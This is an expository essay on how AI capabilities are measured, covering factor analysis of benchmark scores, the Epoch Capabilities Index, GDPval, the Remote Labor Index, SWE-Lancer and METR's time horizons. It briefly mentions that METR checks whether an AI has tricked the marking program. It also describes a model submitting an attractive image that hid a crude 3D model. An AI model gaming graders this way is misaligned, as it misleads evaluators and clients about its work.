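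The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain this. Language models show the same pattern more strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people.

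### How factor analysis works

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation of factor analysis:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's benchmark scores, and f is the list of its levels on the latent variables, called factors. L is a table of loadings, the weights that connect each factor to each benchmark. The last term, e, covers whatever is peculiar to a single benchmark, such as an odd answer format. The analyst observes only the scores, and looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. (Principal component analysis, a related method, leaves out e and so treats all the variation in scores as shared.)

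If a single factor explains standardised benchmark scores, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings on that factor. Suppose two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other, two history benchmarks also correlate at 0.8, and each maths benchmark correlates at 0.3 with each history benchmark. A single factor with loadings of about 0.9 on all four would reproduce the correlations within each subject. It would also imply a correlation of 0.8 between maths and history instead of the observed 0.3, so the analyst needs a second factor.

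Even then, the correlations do not determine what the two factors are. One solution has a maths factor and a history factor that are modestly correlated. Another has a general factor, with a loading of 0.74 on every benchmark, and an uncorrelated second factor, with loadings of +0.5 on maths and −0.5 on history. Both reproduce the correlations exactly. Analysts call the move from one solution to the other a rotation, and usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. Reports of "one general ability" and "several related abilities" may therefore describe much the same data.

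### One factor, three or eight

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They expected to find four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The four-ability model gave no interpretable solution, and a model with a single factor fitted poorly. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor that loaded on all 12 tests and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined, after allowing three pairs of tests to share variance that these factors did not explain. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

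In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance. As the researchers expected with so few models, the fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index whose usual minimum is 0.90. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, produced nearly the same three groups of tasks.

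In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors did not always group tests by their apparent subject. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA was grouped with graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA with understanding long documents. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

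The counts differ partly because the studies used different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps a factor if it accounts for more variance than one average test, and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's threshold is 8.3% of the total variance in a set of 12 tests but only 2.3% in a set of 44 tasks. Burnell and colleagues used a method that balances fit against simplicity. Ilić and Gignac used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those in random tables of the same size. This method gave one factor, but they added a second because a one-factor model fitted badly. Zhu (2026) concludes in *One Capability or Many?* that the count depends on the stopping rule as much as on the data.

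The results of any factor analysis also depend on the tasks included, as Burnell and colleagues point out. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three tests of subject knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. A strong general factor is less surprising in such a battery than in a varied one. Burnell and colleagues' tasks included four direct tests of text prediction, and they could hardly have found a language-modelling factor without them.

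The choice of models may matter most. Suppose four old models have every combination of 20% and 30% scores on maths and law, and four new models have every combination of 70% and 80%. Maths and law scores are uncorrelated within each generation, but their correlation across all eight models is 0.96 because the new models are better at both. A sample that spans several generations will therefore tend to produce a large general factor, even if models of the same age have separate strengths.

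Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined this effect by analysing each period separately on four benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the next six months, and 64% after that, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The last group contained only four models and the first only eight, so the decline is suggestive at best. A few unusual models can also affect the results from a small sample. In Burnell and colleagues' study, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored above 3 on the reasoning factor, the next best model scored about 1, and 23 of the 29 models scored below zero. Those two models are probably a large part of why reasoning appeared as a separate factor.

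### Capability or size

Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so a general factor might mostly reflect size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Kearns tried to separate the general factor from size, using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

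He first ran an ordinary factor analysis with five factors. One of them accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common, and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Model size predicted 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor, although the analysis had used no information about size. Kearns then fitted what he calls the structured capabilities model:

B′ = L(w log n) + E

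Here n is each model's parameter count, w sets how fast each capability grows with size, and E allows for models doing better or worse than their size predicts. B′ is the table of scores after a transformation that corrects for guessing and stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third as following many steps.

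He concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. His own comparison casts doubt on this, because the transformation without any information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Stretching the scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In a simpler and more informative check, he removed the part of each score that size predicted. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of what the tasks have in common but leaves much of it unexplained.

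A table of scores also cannot distinguish a general capability from a proxy for model size, because both would track size if larger models really are more capable in general. Kearns accepts that his analysis cannot establish causes. His model predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

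Developers of the leading models mostly do not publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead, for 96 model configurations on a leaderboard from July 2026. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date predicted about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, so a large general factor remained here too.

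### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the variance, an evaluator might reasonably report just one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they developed with researchers at Google DeepMind. They wanted to compare models across many years, which a single benchmark does not allow, because early models score close to zero on a hard one and recent models score close to 100% on an easy one. Their formula is

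score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the item response formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item, and σ stands for its S-shaped curve, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four fifths of the table's 6,802 cells empty. The method works because some models have been tested on both easy and hard benchmarks. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. An intermediate model scores 88%, so its capability is 2. The intermediate model scores 12% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must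 be 2 units above the model's capability, at 4. A new model has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is also 4. The old and new models have no benchmark in common, but the formula predicts that the new one would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old one 2% on the hard one.

A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks in the table.

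The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If someone adds the same constant δ to every capability and every difficulty, the formula gives

σ(α_b ((C_m + δ) − (D_b + δ))) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

so every prediction stays the same. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also changes nothing. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose, and gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses a different convention. In the table that Epoch AI publishes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no margin of error for either, so these two models evidently fix the scale. On the paper's scale they are at 1.81 and 2.65, which makes one unit there worth about 24 points on the public index. It would be a mistake to call GPT-5 15% more capable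 because 150 is 15% more than 130, since a different zero would give a different percentage.

At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the index at 154, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 153 and GPT-5.2 at 152. The order was uncertain because the intervals overlapped, with Gemini 3 Pro's running from 151.5 to 158.4 and GPT-5.2's from 149.0 to 157.0. Intervals for older models are wider, and GPT-3.5's runs from 104 to 122. Developers have since released stronger models.

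The index is more useful for measuring long trends than for ranking models with similar scores. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the public index. They also found signs that this rate nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their method wrongly detected a change in 38% of simulations with steady progress, so they recommend combining it with other evidence.

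A single index number simplifies a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and some did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The index also depends on how researchers divide up the tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

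### Whether to choose the capabilities in advance

The ADeLe Team, whose members developed the demand scales, objects to this whole family of methods, first because factor analysis can find only capabilities on which models differ. If every model in the table can spell, spelling scores do not vary, and no factor for spelling can appear. The same is true of a skill that every model lacks. This is correct, but how much it matters depends on the decision. It doesn't affect someone choosing among the models in the table, because a skill they all share is no reason to prefer one of them. It does matter to a hospital deciding whether any of them is good enough, because the hospital may need the skill they all lack.

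The Epoch index is less exposed to this problem at the easy end, because benchmarks that recent models have mastered stay in the table and help to place older models on the scale. At the hard end, if every model fails a benchmark, its difficulty must be far above their capability, but the scores cannot show how far. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models do well on them yet.

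The team also objects that the scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the table. In the earlier example, the hard benchmark's difficulty of 4 rested on one middling model. Suppose we add another model that also scores 88% on the easy benchmark but 27% on the hard one. Its results alone would put the hard benchmark at 3. The computer has to settle on a value between 3 and 4, which lowers the middling model's capability although none of its answers have changed. An ADeLe profile does not shift in this way because it is calculated from one model's results alone. The effect on the Epoch index may be small, since Ho and colleagues got very similar results when they varied how many benchmarks a model needed for inclusion. But that test covers only one way of changing the table, and it does not show how a new kind of AI system would affect the scale.

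The team's remaining argument is that researchers cannot consistently hold that language models have only one to three capabilities and also that their abilities are "jagged", or very uneven across tasks. This is too strong, because a general factor that accounts for 66% of the variance leaves a third for uneven performance. More importantly, all models might be uneven in the same way, for instance by being good at recalling facts and poor at tracking objects. Then one factor could account for all the differences between them, and the shared weakness would appear in the table as a set of difficult benchmarks. The team's count also leaves out Maimon and colleagues' eight factors. The objection does hold against anyone who uses a single index to judge whether a model suits a particular job, because two models with the same index can fail at different things. Maimon and colleagues found two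 models with almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, but clearly different skills.

The best defence of derived scales is practical. In a shorter account of their work, Ho and colleagues stress that the method needs very few resources, because it combines existing scores and requires no new tests or user votes. The fit usually takes a few seconds. The method also covers 179 models, compared with the 15 that have ADeLe profiles in Zhou and colleagues' study. Some of the 179 are old models with only total scores available, which are not enough for an ADeLe profile.

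Derived scales also need no theory of the mind, so they can reveal patterns that nobody wrote into a rubric. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, which an overall average would hide. But researchers bring theory back in when they name the factors. Burnell and colleagues relied on a cognitive scientist's judgement of what each task required, and Maimon and colleagues asked two language models to suggest names. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of capabilities matters little as long as evaluators then test which ones predict results. This makes a predefined list a starting point for prediction and weakens any claim that it is the true structure of a model's abilities.

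The approaches differ in what an evaluator must do first with a new task. Suppose a firm wants to know how well various models would check its contracts. With the index, it could test two models, say Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, on a sample. If they scored 40% and 70%, the contracts would have a difficulty of about 2.1 on the paper's scale and a slope of about 1.5. Claude Opus 4, at 2.26, should then score about 57%, unless contracts suit Claude models unusually well or badly. With ADeLe, the firm could rate the contracts and predict scores before testing any model on them, but only for models that already had a profile.

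## The case for measuring real work directly

The firm with the contracts has a simpler option than an index or a profile. It could draw 200 contracts at random from last year's files, give them to each model, and ask its lawyers which results they would accept. If they accept 85% of one model's work, the firm can expect them to accept roughly 85% of its work on other contracts of the same kind, without needing to know the model's capabilities.

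Supporters of task-oriented evaluation argue that most decisions about AI concern particular kinds of work. A hospital may buy an AI system to write discharge letters, and a labour ministry may want to know which jobs are changing. Neither can use a level of 4.3 for logical reasoning without knowing how logical reasoning affects those letters or jobs. Working that out requires assumptions about which capabilities exist, how they combine, and how well a language model can rate a task's demands. An evaluator can mark a representative sample of the letters without making any of these assumptions.

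Benchmarks also have a poor record as evidence of general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues objected that researchers were treating benchmarks such as ImageNet (labelled photographs) and GLUE (language tasks) as measures of general progress in vision or language, although each is a finite collection assembled under particular circumstances. Such claims still often lack evidence. Zhu cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 53.4% of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. Raji's objection applies equally to a few hundred work tasks presented as a measure of "the economy", so it is not in itself an argument for using work tasks.

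*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a test on real work can show what an AI system can do before firms have reorganised around it. Economists can follow AI's effects through adoption, usage and growth figures, but these arrive late because a technology can take years or decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did.

### The logic of a sample

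The statistics are those of an opinion poll. The evaluator defines a universe of tasks, such as all the contracts the firm reviewed last year, draws n of them at random, and calculates the success rate p. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system succeeds on 60% of 220 randomly drawn tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 220) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. Its success rate across the whole universe of tasks is probably between 53.5% and 66.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The size of the universe hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. The margin depends only on the random draw, so it holds whatever causes the failures, even if they follow no pattern that anyone can identify, which would ruin a capability profile.

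The 60% applies only to that universe. If the firm starts to review leases, there is no guarantee that the result holds for them. And if the lawyers pick 220 contracts they remember, the formula still gives a margin of 6.5 points, but the real error could be 20. A larger sample chosen the same way would be more misleading, because 2,200 remembered contracts would give a margin of only 2 points around the wrong number.

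High reliability is hard to establish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each level of task length. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 random tasks without a failure, so completing them all is reasonable evidence that a system fails less often than that. The share of faulty tasks must also be far below 1%, or the faults would obscure the system's own failure rate.

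### Comparing AI work with an expert's

GDPval is the broadest of the well-known attempts to sample professional work. Patwardhan and her colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that are mainly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks, after weighting, can be done on a computer. They took the task lists from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had GPT-4o decide which tasks were digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

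Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the expert's own finished product. In one, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

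OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used these for its main results. Graders from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The score is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the AI's product to be as good as the expert's or better. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since Grok's products sometimes included its name.

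When GDPval was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the top score, 84.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include other tests of professional work but no GDPval score.

Patwardhan and colleagues argued that their measure has no upper limit, because a strong model can replace the human expert as the standard of comparison. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now does something similar, comparing models with one another on the GDPval tasks and turning the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of about 25 points. Buyers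 can use these ratings to choose between models, although the top three are too close to separate. But the ratings don't measure how often a model's work is as good as an expert's, which was the original attraction of GDPval.

The original scores can feed directly into a calculation of costs. Suppose an expert asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole task personally if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

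M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the time to check the draft, H the time the expert would need alone, and w the model's win rate. On the public tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the expert, but the expert finished only 1.12 times faster with its help. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the expert would have taken longer than by working alone. On these figures a model has to win about 28% of the time before it is worth consulting at all.

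This calculation leaves out the harm done by catastrophic mistakes. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work products that had lost and called about 3% of them catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. A hospital would care more about those failures than about the minutes saved.

### Work that clients paid for

The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks knew they were writing a test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead bought work that freelancers had already finished, in most cases for paying clients. They hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, collected 550 projects, and ended up with 240 after review, including some from other sources. One project was to make five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was to produce furniture layouts and bathroom designs for an apartment. The median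 project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's product. Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority says yes.

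At release the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were elementary. Of the AI products, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some reports, such as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1%, because it had attempted only 218 of the projects when US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

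Better working conditions explain part of the rise. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it accepted them. Some of the earliest systems had one hour and little suitable software. But Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the organisers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models.

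SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, applies the same idea to programming. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), it contains over 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, for which clients paid $1 million in total. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*. In the coding jobs, the model has to change the software so that it passes tests written by engineers. In the management jobs, it chooses among several proposals for solving a problem and succeeds if it picks the one the real manager chose. A model "earns" the price of each job it gets right.

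Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when the benchmark was released. The Decoder reported that it earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800 on the public part, and it would have earned over $400,000 on the full set. Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI’s SWE-Lancer Benchmark* (2025) gives its success rates as 26.2% on coding jobs and 44.9% on management jobs. The second figure probably overstates its ability, because a model choosing among a few proposals will sometimes guess right. These results are now of historical interest, since today's models are far better programmers, and OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra do not include SWE-Lancer.

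Two measures of "real work" can give very different impressions of the same model. GPT-5.5 matched or beat the expert in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing and produce mainly office documents, whereas the Remote Labor Index has many projects involving video, 3D models and sound. A capability-oriented evaluator would want to explain the gap, perhaps by weak visual perception, and use the explanation to predict results on a third kind of work. A task-oriented evaluator would call the gap the best reason to test a model on the work one wants it to do. Both responses are reasonable, but neither supports using a single figure for how much real work AI can do.

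### How direct the measurement is

The sampling argument depends on a random draw, and none of these benchmarks has one. GDPval's organisers could not sample at random from all the work that accountants or nurses do, because no list of it exists. They asked selected experts to think of suitable tasks, and the 220 public ones touch on 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists. Freelancers chose which of their old projects to sell to the Remote Labor Index, and received an average of $41 per sample. The 6.5-point margin therefore describes how much the score would vary if the organisers repeated the same process, and does not cover the difference between the tasks they collected and the work people do.

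The margin also applies only to the sample as a whole. With five public tasks for each occupation, a 60% success rate for pharmacists, for example, would have a margin of about 43 points, and the formula is unreliable for so few tasks. With all 30 tasks, the margin would be about 18 points. Having several graders look at each product reduces the error from grading but not the error from having so few tasks.

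Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) come closer to a defined universe of tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from O*NET's list and collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. They found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. But their universe contains only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so even this large sample cannot show what share of all work AI can do.

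Organisers also reject tasks that are awkward to test. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting to see results, as with search-engine marketing. They also excluded content writing and related categories, partly because AI can already do many of those projects. The second exclusion lowers the measured automation rate. If the excluded writing work made up a tenth of freelance projects and a model could do 90% of it, a rate of 15.8% on the rest would become about 23% overall. Excluding projects that involve clients or teams probably raises the rate, and nobody knows the net effect.

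Brand and Burnham say the main limit on what these benchmarks show is missing context. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the system receives one complete set of instructions with all the files it needs, works alone, and hands in one product. An office worker has to find out what the manager wants, search through files for several projects, and remember the company's policies. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law, adds some of this mess by surrounding the useful files with irrelevant ones. But its makers also revised tasks to make them harder for AI, which may have made them less typical of real work.

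OpenAI's researchers measured part of the effect by cutting GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

### Who decides whether the work is good

Grading mistakes and differences of opinion also make scores a less accurate measure of the quality of the work. Two experts who graded the same GDPval product agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement with a win or a loss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If all the disagreement came from random mistakes, each expert would be wrong about 18% of the time, which would pull every score towards 50%. A model that truly matched the experts on 20% of tasks would then score about 31%. But some of the disagreement is surely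 about taste, since graders also considered style and layout, and in those cases there may be no correct verdict.

The Remote Labor Index reports much higher agreement, 94.4%, but evaluators could agree that often by chance because they rejected nearly everything in the first round. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the products would agree about 95% of the time, because both would almost always say no. Mazeika and colleagues' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every product that evaluators had accepted, and two of them reviewed a random 50 projects and found no wrongly rejected products. The team expects agreement to fall as AI products improve and their flaws become harder to spot.

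Expert graders are expensive, so organisers have tried to replace them with AI. GDPval's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points below their agreement with each other. It did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it was built on GPT-5 and models tend to score their own output higher. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until its results matched the automation rate that human evaluators had found for four earlier models, about 3%. On newer models, the judge's rates were more than twice those of human evaluators, at 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8.

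For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom design that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which is the kind of computer use that AI agents are still poor at. An automated judge can therefore be reliable for old models and misleading for new ones, and the organisers will not find out unless people keep checking it. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing them.

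### Replies

Patwardhan and colleagues concede most of these limits. They describe GDPval as a first version, plan to add more interaction and context, and do not regard their automated grader as a full substitute for experts. Brand and Burnham argue that the benchmarks are already useful, because a system that improves on isolated tasks will probably become more useful as an assistant. They do not think a high score would show that AI can take over whole jobs. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

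A more general reply is that capability-oriented evaluators face the same difficulties and others of their own. The items behind an ADeLe profile are also self-contained and easy to grade, and language models helped to grade them. An evaluator who uses such a profile to predict performance in an office must also generalise from test to office, starting from items that look even less like office work. The assumptions behind a work sample are also easier to check. Organisers can remove instructions and see how the results change, ask a second panel of experts, or, at greater cost, run a trial in a workplace.

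This argument supports work samples well, but it gives weaker support for calling them "direct". A firm that tests a system on a random sample of its own contracts, and has the lawyers who will use the output mark it, comes very close to measuring what it wants to know. GDPval measures how well a system produces documents from complete instructions, as judged by experts who will never use them. Anyone who uses its results to predict the future of accountancy is inferring performance on untested work, as capability-oriented evaluators do, but without a stated theory of how the tested and untested work are related.

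### Price and difficulty

According to METR, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a SWE-Lancer job and the models' success rate. A correlation would have helped, because researchers could then have used price to estimate how hard a task is for AI. One would also expect models to succeed more often on the cheaper jobs, since a client who paid $5,000 presumably got more hours of skilled work than one who paid $50. The METR researcher who discusses this finding says he still does not know the reason.

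Prices may be a poor guide to the work involved. A client might pay more because a job is urgent or tedious, and a $50 bug can be very hard to trace. The Decoder reports that models often found the faulty section of code but failed to understand the underlying cause. A cheap repair may require that kind of understanding as much as an expensive feature does.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Remote Labor Index shows a similar pattern with working time. Price and hours are closely correlated there (0.785 on logarithmic scales), yet models did not succeed less often on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything did slightly better. The Center for AI Safety explains that AI still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, while models finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours. On GDPval, by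 contrast, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

The mix of work may explain the difference. Suppose a model completes 40% of short programming projects and 30% of long ones, but only 5% of short music projects and 2% of long ones. Length makes both kinds harder. But if four fifths of the short projects are music and four fifths of the long ones are programming, the model will complete 12% of all short projects and about 24% of all long ones. An evaluator could test this explanation by comparing short and long projects within each kind of work. The Remote Labor Index has only about ten projects per category, too few for this comparison. METR's time horizons, which use human working time as a scale of difficulty, come mostly from software and research tasks.

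## Task length as a common scale: METR's time horizons

The time a person needs for a task is a good guide to whether AI will succeed on METR's tasks, but not on the projects in the Remote Labor Index. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers the explanation that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out single steps. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%.

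### How METR calculates a horizon

The test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience and times them on the tasks, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else who tries the task.

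METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, although the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that about four people typically attempt a task, but that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

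METR then gives each task to the AI several times, normally six, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the AI has tricked the marking program. The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula, with the logarithm of t as the item's difficulty and the logarithm of h as the model's level. The fitted h and s are the values that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. Related tasks each count for less, so a family of 16 has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks.

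Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. Each time the length of a task doubles, the odds of success shrink to about 55% of what they were (e^(−0.6) = 0.55):

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. That is ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes.

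With a slope of 0.8, a model with the same two-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 36 minutes. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope, so results on long tasks affect its predictions for short ones. Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the original study, points out that a model can get better at very long tasks and end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten its curve.

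A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unsupervised. An AI that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person. METR counts a task as long only if it is a single coherent piece of work, such as debugging a system where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The hours are based on a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

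### From minutes to a working week

The original study, in March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

By January 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks, so for version 1.1 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says this increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and narrowed the error bars for recent models. The update also made progress look faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about 3.3 times a year on the old trend. METR had already suggested in 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points.

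The extra tasks were soon not enough to measure the newest models reliably. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

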